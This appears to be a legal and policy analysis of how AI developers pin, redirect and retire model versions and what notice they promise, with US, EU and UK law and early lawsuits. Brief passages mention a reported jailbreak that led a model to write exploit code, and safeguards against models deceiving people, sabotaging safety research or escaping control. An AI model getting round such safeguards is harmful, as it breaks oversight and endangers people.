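Facchini, who ran the year-apart test of GPT-4.1, also read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and the host Together AI on October 29, 2026, and sorted 43 passages by how they addressed notice, names, unannounced changes and contract rights. Facchini was the only person sorting, with help from a language model, so the totals depend on one person's reading.

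### What a fixed name guarantees

Anthropic makes the firmest statement, writing that the model behind an ID "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID" and that any updated version gets a new ID. Facchini found four companies that offer fixed names and counts only Anthropic as promising without restrictions that the model will stay the same. But the promise doesn't cover the routing, filters or default settings around the model.

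Anthropic promises not to change a model's "configuration", but it is unclear what that word covers. Anthropic also warns that sampling logic can change, and many engineers would call that configuration. If Anthropic changed how a snapshot picks its tokens, a customer could argue that it had broken the promise. Anthropic would probably have the better argument, because the warning is more specific. Anthropic also tells customers who notice different behaviour under a stable ID that an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause", but they have no way to check this.

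OpenAI's wording is broader than Anthropic's but looser. It offers snapshots so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, which is what customers want, whereas Anthropic promises only to keep certain parts unchanged. But OpenAI describes consistency as the purpose of snapshots and does not guarantee it. According to Facchini, OpenAI also states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. A customer who had read both statements could object to a large change in a snapshot's answers but would have little basis for objecting to a small one.

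Anthropic's wording used to be closer to OpenAI's. In late 2025, Anthropic still told developers that the date in a snapshot's name let them "rely on stable performance across different environments". The current wording gives customers less basis for complaints about faults like the bugs of summer 2025, which did not change the models' weights.

Claude Fable 5's return on July 1, 2026 shows how much Anthropic can change within its exclusions. Anthropic had withdrawn the model on June 12 under a US export control directive. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic (2026) trained a new classifier to block the technique, and said it would notify users whenever a request was blocked and send that request to Opus 4.8.

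Facchini notes that the weights were unchanged, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the result as "a new version of Fable 5". The change might have affected some security teams as much as a new version would. Anthropic itself said that the technique involved only routine defensive work, and a team doing such work could now get its answers from a weaker model. Still, Anthropic did not break its promise, which excludes the layer it changed, and it announced the change with a date.

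### Names that move

Moving an alias breaks no promise if customers know it moves. According to Facchini, Mistral warns that changes can affect users of its aliases without notice. Google Cloud writes that its auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model".

The name `deepseek-chat`, which DeepSeek has offered since May 2024, looks more like a product than a pointer, so it is easier to misread. Abraham and Bucknall report that when DeepSeek released V2.5, it kept both `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-coder` for backward compatibility and upgraded both to the new model. Software that used either name kept running, but a customer who had compared the two models and chosen `deepseek-coder` for programming now got the same model as `deepseek-chat` users. DeepSeek recorded these upgrades in its public release notes, so anyone who read them knew that the names did not refer to fixed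 models.

Google's redirect of `gemini-3.7-flash` is harder to defend because that name contains a version number. Google made the model generally available on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was to last until December 31. On September 1 it added a video feature to the model, and the next day released Gemini 3.8 Flash. On October 8, eight weeks after launch, Google declared 3.7 deprecated and began routing requests for it to 3.8. The changelog contains no earlier warning. Google also began routing requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to 3.6 on the same day.

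Most customers probably got a better model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the new version scored 90.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, against 81.6% for 3.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the new version scored slightly lower, at 45.4% against 45.7%. A customer who had adjusted prompts to suit 3.7 would still have to retest them.

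Facchini found that Google states no notice period for stable versions, so Google didn't break one. It also disclosed the redirect in a dated changelog entry. Customers have a better complaint about the version name. Google offers aliases for people who want the newest model, so someone who asks for 3.7 by number has good reason to expect 3.7. According to Facchini, nothing in the model's response shows that 3.8 has answered instead. The introductory price strengthens the expectation a little, because advertising a price until December suggests that Google plans to sell the model until then, though it doesn't promise this.

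Google has also redirected preview models, which it offers before general release. In March 2026 it pointed `gemini-3-pro-preview` to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Developers reported a more confusing case in May 2025, when requests for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` began going to a newer version. A date in a model name normally marks a snapshot, so customers who chose that name could reasonably think they had pinned the March model. Google could answer that it had warned them by calling the model a preview.

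Customers can't always tell which model names refer to a fixed version. In the forum post *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a Google customer asked whether Google had swapped the model, because their scores for short audio clips had become less consistent. The customer also asked, "is there a model name we can use that never changes?" Google's changelog records no swap in those weeks, and changes to Google's servers could also have made the scores less consistent.

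When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail with an error message instead of being redirected to another model. The failure stops the customer's software, so the customer badly needs advance notice, but nobody can overlook the change. A redirect keeps the software running and leaves customers to discover the new model from a changelog or from odd results. Facchini found that Together AI gives two to three weeks' notice before removing a model but only three days before redirecting requests to another. The shorter notice makes sense if the main danger is an outage, but three days is very little time to test a replacement.

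### Stated and actual notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The minimum is three months for specialized variants and image generators, and previews may get as little as two weeks. The table compares promised minimums with the notice companies gave, using Facchini's analysis and the dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish.

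| Company | Stated minimum | Model | Announced | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | `mistral-large-2411` | February 27, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
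| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 (redirect) | None |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 (redirect) | 11 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not known | May 14, 2026 | Not known |

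Facchini highlights GPT-4.1 and `mistral-large-2411`, the two models in the study with data on both the stated minimum notice period and the actual one. Each got three months' notice when the stated minimum was six.

The evidence against OpenAI is strong. Its own page gives the same two dates for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and two snapshots of GPT-4o. OpenAI had published the six-month minimum by early August 2026 and still had it on the page in mid-November, so the minimum almost certainly applied on October 14. On October 1, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 the full six months. Developers noticed the difference, and one titled a thread on OpenAI's community forum "Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, mini - without required notice".

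OpenAI might rely on its exception for safety or compliance, but it has given no reason for the shorter period. GPT-4o's history of flattering users might justify an early retirement. It is less clear why GPT-4.1 mini would need one, or why a model too risky to offer for six more months would be safe to offer for three. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release because of a government order, and could not have given proper notice. A developer that uses an exception should at least say so, because otherwise customers can't distinguish an emergency from a missed deadline. OpenAI can still meet its commitment by moving the shutdown to April 14, 2027.

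Mistral can't, because it has already retired the model. But the evidence that Mistral broke a promise is weaker. Facchini read its policy in October, eight months after the company announced the retirement, and Mistral might have introduced the six-month minimum in between. The same doubt applies to the 11 days' notice that Google gave for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Two missed notice periods don't show that developers usually ignore their policies. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave between 60 and 189 days' notice for every retirement it has announced, so it has always met its current 60-day minimum, though that is much easier to meet than a six-month one.

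OpenAI promises to notify customers of deprecations both by email and on its deprecations page. In November 2026, a user complained in a forum thread that the page had no entry matching an email about the shutdown of some text-to-speech models. By November 18, the page listed the shutdown, with a notice date of October 1. If the complaint was right, OpenAI at first gave only one of the two promised notices, and a customer who missed the email had less than the stated period to prepare.

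A notice period applies only to the company that offers it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Some customers could therefore keep using the model for another 143 days by switching to Bedrock, although its filters may be different.

### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI's minimum periods cover the API. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had a less formal assurance from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

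When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period, as Willison (2025) described in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Many users objected, including some who preferred GPT-4o for creative work, role-play or emotional conversations. The next day, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for paying users and monitor their usage. On August 12 he wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

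On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI explained that newer models now had more of the warmth people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model until April 3, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

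Altman's statement was a promise under both Scanlon's and Owens's theories. He was reassuring people who had just lost the model without warning, and he said what OpenAI would do. The promise is weak because "plenty" doesn't specify a length of time. OpenAI could argue that its users had known since August that the model might be removed, and that they can choose another model from a menu in seconds, while a company may need months to rewrite and test its software.

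By OpenAI's own standards, 15 days was short notice. In its API policy, it calls two weeks "much shorter notice" and advises businesses not to depend on preview models unless they can move that quickly. It gave developers three months before removing `chatgpt-4o-latest`, its alias for the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. In May 2026, it gave ChatGPT users 90 days before retiring o3 and 30 before retiring GPT-4.5. OpenAI also knew that time mattered, since it had restored GPT-4o partly because users said they needed longer to adapt. On any ordinary reading of "plenty of notice", OpenAI broke Altman's promise, though this is harder to prove than a missed six-month minimum because Altman gave no number.

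### Promises on a page that can change

A missed notice period is the clearest candidate for breach because there is little to dispute. The developer specifies the length of notice and controls both the announcement and the shutdown. OpenAI says it gives notice so that customers can test replacements and finish moving to them. A customer can detect short notice by comparing the announcement and shutdown dates, whereas detecting a changed snapshot may take thousands of calls and a statistical test.

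The main counter-argument is that these periods appear in documentation the developer can edit, not in the contract. Facchini found no contract in which the company commits to keeping a particular model stable or to announcing changes. Anthropic's 60-day period does not appear in its commercial terms. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability, and Mistral's require "reasonable" notice without specifying a number of days. OpenAI's customers can end the agreement if the company materially reduces the service's functionality. Facchini says customers have the right to leave but are not entitled to a stable model. A developer could therefore argue that its published period describes current practice and was never meant to be binding.

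That argument does little to defend OpenAI in the case of GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have changed its six-month minimum, but it left the minimum on its page while giving three months' notice. People can revise many of their promises, but the current version binds them until they do. How a court would rule is a separate question, and OpenAI's warranty that its services match their documentation may help the customer.

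The argument is stronger when a developer edits its deprecation page before announcing a shutdown. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI added image generators to the models that get only three months' notice. It also deleted a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety required a faster retirement. On November 10 it announced that `gpt-image-2` would shut down in three months. In June it had given older image models six months' notice, and a customer who adopted `gpt-image-2` over the summer had reason to expect the same.

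Anthropic made a larger cut to its notice period. In the September 2024 version of *Model Deprecations*, the company promised at least six months' notice before retiring publicly released models, with a stated exception for the little-used Claude 1 family. It also gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. For the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that date was June 2025. Anthropic kept the model available until October 2025 but gave only 76 days' notice before retiring it. The company has since replaced the guaranteed dates with "tentative" ones, such as "not sooner than November 9, 2027" for Claude Fable 5.2.

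Whether the developer broke its commitment to these customers depends on which customers the old notice period covered. If it covered anyone who chose a model while that period was on the page, then on Scanlon's theory only those customers could release the developer from it, and quietly editing the page would not end the obligation. If it covered only retirements announced while it was on the page, the developer was free to shorten it. Neither company said which it meant. The second reading is more natural for a general policy, but the first better fits the reason for giving notice, since customers choose a model partly on how long they can expect to keep it.

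A more formal commitment is not always more useful to customers. Anthropic has written that it is "committing to preserving the weights" of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This wording is firmer than that of any notice period, but customers can't send requests to a model in storage, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept the files.

Microsoft avoids much of the uncertainty by setting a model's retirement date when it launches the model on Azure. For generally available models, the date is 18 months after launch. Microsoft publishes the date in machine-readable form and calls its timelines "commitments", but it reserves the right to retire a model sooner over security or compliance problems. Because each date applies to a particular model, a later change to the general policy would not obviously alter it, and a customer could see at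 once if Microsoft moved it.

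## Contract and consumer law on unannounced changes

A customer who sues over an unannounced change will face the developer's change clause, which is the part of the terms of service that reserves the right to alter the product or service. If that clause covers every possible update, even a firm statement on a documentation page may be unenforceable. US law limits such clauses in several ways. European law limits them much more, but only for consumers.

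### What change clauses allow

In its December 2024 consumer terms for users outside Europe, OpenAI reserved the right to update its terms or its services "from time to time". It promised at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would materially harm users, but made no such promise about changes to the services, such as a switch to a weaker model. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic went further and reserved a right to modify, suspend or discontinue the service at any time without notice.

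Business customers get little more protection. All the contracts Facchini read reserve a right to change or discontinue the service. Mistral gives 30 days' notice of changes to its terms, and Anthropic's commercial terms allow termination for convenience on 30 days' notice. Neither notice period applies to changes in a model's behavior.

A change clause permits a developer to change its service, but it doesn't make the developer's other statements true. If a developer lowers a default setting and leaves the old value on its help page, the page is now false and misleads customers who rely on it, even though the clause may have allowed the change.

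Contract law usually prefers a specific term to a general one. If a customer's order form guarantees a model until June, a general right to change the service probably doesn't let the developer withdraw the model in March. But most statements about models are on web pages, and business contracts often contain an "entire agreement" clause that excludes anything outside the contract. OpenAI's warranty that its services match their documentation helps customers because it brings the documentation into the agreement.

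A court may also ask whether the developer used its right to change the model in good faith. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and the duty matters most where one side has discretion over what the other receives. But in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), the state's supreme court held that this duty can't forbid something the contract expressly permits. A customer would therefore have a weak argument if the contract plainly allowed changes without notice.

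### Express warranty

American sellers can also bind themselves through what they say about a product. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted in some form, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample, if what the seller said or showed becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". Merely praising the goods doesn't create a warranty. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, so the rule is closer to Atiyah's view of promising than to Owens's.

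On this test, "our smartest model yet" is praise, while "accepts inputs of up to one million tokens" is a statement of fact. A disclaimer elsewhere wouldn't easily cancel the second statement. Under section 2-316, a court tries to read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent, and if it can't reasonably do so, it normally enforces the warranty.

Article 2 probably doesn't cover a hosted model, because it applies to goods, which the Code defines as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, partly because the buyer received it on a physical medium. A ChatGPT subscriber receives no copy of the model, which stays on the developer's servers. A court could easily call this arrangement a service, which Article 2 doesn't govern. Some courts apply the Code's rules to similar contracts by analogy, but a customer can't count on a court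 doing so.

Timing is another obstacle, because a warranty about goods normally concerns their condition at delivery unless the seller explicitly extends it to future performance. If a developer weakened a model in April, its description could still have been true when the customer signed up in January. A monthly subscriber could reply that each renewal is a new purchase and that the developer repeated the description each time. A company with a one-year contract would find that argument harder to make. OpenAI's documentation warranty avoids both problems because it expressly applies to services and covers their performance during the contract.

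### Changing the contract itself

Two US cases are often cited against companies that rewrite their terms at will. Both concern changes to a contract's terms rather than to a product, so they are of limited use to someone whose model got worse.

Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online. Talk America took over the business and posted a revised contract on its website without otherwise telling customers. The new contract added charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas had no reason to visit the site because he paid by automatic credit card charge. When he discovered the charges and sued, Talk America tried to send the case to arbitration under the new terms.

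In 2007 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Douglas. The court reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer until the customer accepts it, and Douglas couldn't accept an offer he didn't know about. It held that parties "have no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". It added that customers would otherwise have to compare every word of the posted contract with their own (Kim 2007, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website*). The court did not discuss what kind of notice would have been enough, which Ramasastry (2007) regretted.

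The ruling is relevant to the notice periods that Anthropic and OpenAI shortened by editing their pages. If such a period is part of a customer's contract, posting a shorter one doesn't bind a customer who never heard of it. But a developer would argue that the period was never in the contract, and *Douglas* doesn't help decide whether it was.

The second case began when Blockbuster, a film rental company, shared its customers' choices with Facebook. Cathryn Harris sued under a privacy law, and Blockbuster invoked an arbitration clause in its terms. Those terms let the company change anything "at any time, and at its sole discretion" and "with or without notice".

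In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to enforce Blockbuster's arbitration clause. Blockbuster could rewrite the clause after a dispute had begun, so its promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning that it committed the company to nothing. It made no difference that Blockbuster had never tried to change its terms retroactively. The court contrasted the clause with an employer's arbitration program that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. That employer could not apply amendments to disputes it already knew about, and had to give ten days' notice before ending the program.

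The law professor Eric Goldman (2009), in *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!*, called Blockbuster's wording "industry-standard and entirely typical". The *Harris* ruling gave companies a practical reason to drop it, since a company that reserves unlimited power to change its terms may lose the clause that keeps customers out of court. But the judge struck down only the arbitration clause, under Texas law, and didn't decide whether Blockbuster could remove half its films without notice. A customer who relied on *Harris* might win the right to sue an AI developer in court, but would still have to show that the change to the model was wrongful.

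### Deception in US law

Consumer protection law asks what a company led people to believe, so it can reach conduct that the contract allows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. It has used the same test for deception since 1984, as described in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A company deceives if:

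1. it makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead
2. the people misled are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances
3. the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about the product

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a developer meant to deceive anyone. A silent update could make the developer's conduct deceptive in two ways. The developer might keep running an advertisement that the update has made false. Or it might keep charging subscribers who reasonably assume that nothing important has changed, which would be deception by omission. Omission is harder to prove because most people know that online services change, so the FTC would need to show that subscribers expected the feature that changed to stay the same.

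The current FTC prefers the first kind of case. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), it has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. It acted against Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was trained on a broad range of material and was therefore more accurate for ordinary users. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. An AI developer that advertised a capability and then quietly removed it would be making a similar false claim. The FTC also protects small businesses, as its action against Air AI showed, so some API customers could benefit.

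### The FTC's 2024 warning

In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies in the title of a post that "quietly changing your terms of service could be unfair or deceptive". The post is about personal data, though people sometimes cite it as if it covered any quiet change to an AI product. Its main sentence, quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), concerns companies that adopt "more permissive data practices", such as using customers' data to train AI, and disclose this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. One of its precedents was the case of Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had changed its privacy policy and shared customers' data without telling them.

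The FTC's 2024 warning, *AI (and other) Companies*, seems to have survived the change of administration. In 2025 the agency took down three posts on AI from Lina Khan's time as chair, but the warning is not among those listed in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025). The agency had earlier removed four years of posts from its business guidance blog, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*, but the warning appeared on a separate technology blog. The FTC's search site still listed the warning in May 2026. However, the post was never a binding rule, and a court would give more weight to the 1984 test behind it.

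### A proposal on hidden steering

A newer FTC document is more relevant to silent updates. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed aims. President Trump had ordered the statement as part of a campaign against state AI laws such as Colorado's. The announcement (FTC, 2026) is mainly about "undisclosed ideological objectives", but the argument applies more broadly. Companies market their models as trying to give the best answer they can, so a company that secretly makes a model pursue something else may be deceiving its users.

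The proposal does not treat a wrong answer that results from technical limits as deceptive in itself, though a company can still deceive people about how often such answers occur. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). PPC Land adds that the further a product departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure must be.

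Anthropic first disclosed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard deep in a system card, a disclosure that would probably have fallen short of that standard. Anthropic had already dropped the safeguard when the FTC published its proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

Critics doubt that the FTC could apply its idea. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that every model reflects its developer's choices at every stage, so there is no "unaltered" version to measure steering against. It also considers those choices protected speech. Sayyed (2026) accepted part of the proposal as settled law, including the principle that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. EFF's point about baselines is strong against claims that a developer biased a model from the start, but weaker against a silent update, because the model customers used the day before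 provides a baseline.

The FTC Act doesn't let individuals sue, so they have to use state laws, as PlayStation 3 owners did against Sony. California's laws are especially important because many AI companies are based there.

### The EU's Digital Content Directive

European consumers have rights that a developer can't remove in its terms. The Digital Content Directive of 2019, which each EU country has put into its own law, covers digital services that consumers get in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data. It can therefore cover a free chatbot, but it doesn't protect businesses that buy API access.

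A service must match its contract, including the contract's description of it. Under Article 8, it must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for services of its type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. The developer's public statements, particularly in advertising, help determine what the consumer can reasonably expect. The developer is not responsible for a statement if it shows that it didn't know of the statement and couldn't reasonably have known, that it had corrected the statement before the consumer signed up, or that the statement couldn't have influenced the decision to buy.

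This gives system cards and launch posts a legal role that they lack in most US contracts. A published test score can affect what a subscriber may expect even if it isn't a promise. A subscription service must also stay in conformity for as long as the contract lasts, so the timing problem in US law doesn't arise.

Article 19 deals directly with change clauses. A developer may always make changes that keep the service in conformity, such as fixing a security hole. It may go beyond that only if:

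- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the developer informs the consumer of the change in a clear and comprehensible way

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the developer must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, unless the developer lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

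A bare right to change the service at any time fails the first condition, because it gives no reason. The directive's preamble gives examples of valid reasons, including a new technical environment and an increased number of users. A developer short of computing power could therefore write a lawful clause allowing it to reduce the service, but it would still have to tell people when it did. Read literally, this duty to tell people covers even small changes and improvements. A developer that adjusts its model every week might satisfy the rule with a regular notice in the app, but the EU's highest court has not settled how much detail such a notice needs.

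The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 takes a similar approach. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. Under section 40, a trader may modify it if the contract allows this, but the modified version must meet the same standards. The act has no equivalent of Article 19's detailed notice rules. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as digital content or as a service. If it is a service, what a trader tells a consumer can become a term of the contract. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

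### A model that reasons less

Suppose Maria pays 20 dollars or euros a month for a chatbot, mainly for help with her taxes. The developer advertises "deeper reasoning for hard problems", and she always picks the setting called High. In April the developer halves the time High spends on each question because it doesn't have enough computers to meet demand. It doesn't change the label or the advertisement, and it tells nobody. The answers Maria gets now contain more mistakes.

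If she lives in California, her contract claim is weak. The terms let the developer change the service, and "deeper reasoning" doesn't specify an amount that a court could enforce. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code may not apply. Her claim would be much stronger if a help page had stated how long the High setting works on a problem, or had promised that the setting would stay constant.

Her claim for deception is stronger, because she chose High based on what the developer said about it, and the change affected what she was paying for. The developer would reply that High only means more reasoning than Medium, which is still true. Her best answer is that the developer knew subscribers were paying for the extra reasoning and let them believe they were still getting as much. The FTC's proposal might not help her, because it concerns hidden objectives and allows for models' resource limits.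 A developer that cuts reasoning to cope with demand could say that it was still aiming for the best answer within those limits.

Maria would also have to show that she lost money. Her loss would probably be the difference between what she paid and what the weaker service was worth, which might be a few dollars a month. Hardly anyone would sue alone over that little, so her case depends on a class action, which an enforceable arbitration clause could prevent.

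In Germany or France, she wouldn't need to prove that the developer deceived her. The developer broke Article 19 because it changed the service more than was needed to keep it in conformity and didn't inform her, even if its contract gave growing demand as a valid reason. If the weaker service also fell below what she could reasonably expect, she could ask the developer to restore it and, if it didn't, claim a price reduction for the affected months. She could also end the contract, unless the developer proved that the fault was minor. For a continuing service, the developer generally has to prove conformity, which matters because only the developer knows how long its model was reasoning.

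The European claim has weak points too. The directive doesn't set a remedy for a missing notice alone, so if the answers were still good enough, Maria's rights would depend on national law. She also has to discover the change, and she may instead decide that the chatbot is bad at taxes and cancel.

### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a silently degraded AI service. The closest decisions are the French and Italian penalties against Apple for slowing old iPhones. But subscribers filed at least three proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California in the summer of 2026.

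The most advanced case is *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), in which Karl Kahn accuses Anthropic of misleading people about its expensive Claude Max plans, which it advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage". According to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, the company replied that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates. On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed some claims but let the main ones proceed (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading", which is a low bar because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The case also concerns how much customers could use Claude, not how well it worked.

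The suit against Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, comes closer to a silent update. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) reports that subscribers to the $20-a-month plan allege the company sharply cut their access to its Deep Research feature and sent their questions to less capable models without adequate disclosure. They say this happened partway through their fixed subscription terms, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. If they can prove it, the fixed term will help them, because customers who can't leave early depend more on the service staying the same.

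Maria's case most resembles Isabelo Pascual's lawsuit against Anthropic. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), he alleges that Anthropic kept charging Claude subscribers in full during the spring of 2026, while faults weakened Claude Code's reasoning and made it lose context and repeat tasks. He also complains of a change on March 26 that used up subscribers' allowances faster at busy times. Many users had noticed a decline. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering".

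Pascual has evidence that most customers in his position lack, because Anthropic published the causes and dates. Anthropic can point out that it later reset and raised its usage limits, which may reduce any refund. Pascual will probably still have a harder task than Kahn, because a court can compare "20x more usage" with what subscribers received but has no such figure for how well Claude Code was supposed to reason.

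## What AI laws require to be reported, and after how large a change

Consumer law mostly protects customers who got less than they paid for. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws about the most powerful AI models, mainly because those models could endanger the public. The laws require large developers to produce safety frameworks, test reports and other documents that many already published by choice, and developers can be penalized for some of what they write. Whether a developer must report a change to a model already in use usually depends on how large the change is, and the laws are vague about how to measure that.

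### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning those whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on large developers, which, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, are those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must:

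- publish a framework that explains how it tests its frontier models for catastrophic risk and what protections it applies, and comply with that framework
- publish any materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model"
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

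The law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that "catastrophic risk" covers only a material, foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A decline in a model's programming ability does not meet this definition.

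The transparency report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information, so OpenAI and Anthropic must now publish some of what they had put in their cards voluntarily.

The duty to comply with the framework has a larger effect, because it makes binding many sentences that would otherwise be aims or descriptions of current practice. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to write about them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a missing report or a false statement.

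Developers can weaken the framework and then have up to 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. They can also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether developers comply with California's SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies. It also says California still has to settle how detailed developers' frameworks should be. The level of detail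 matters for changes to deployed models because a vague framework is hard to violate.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

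OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

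Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The Midas Project also doubted the claim about autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

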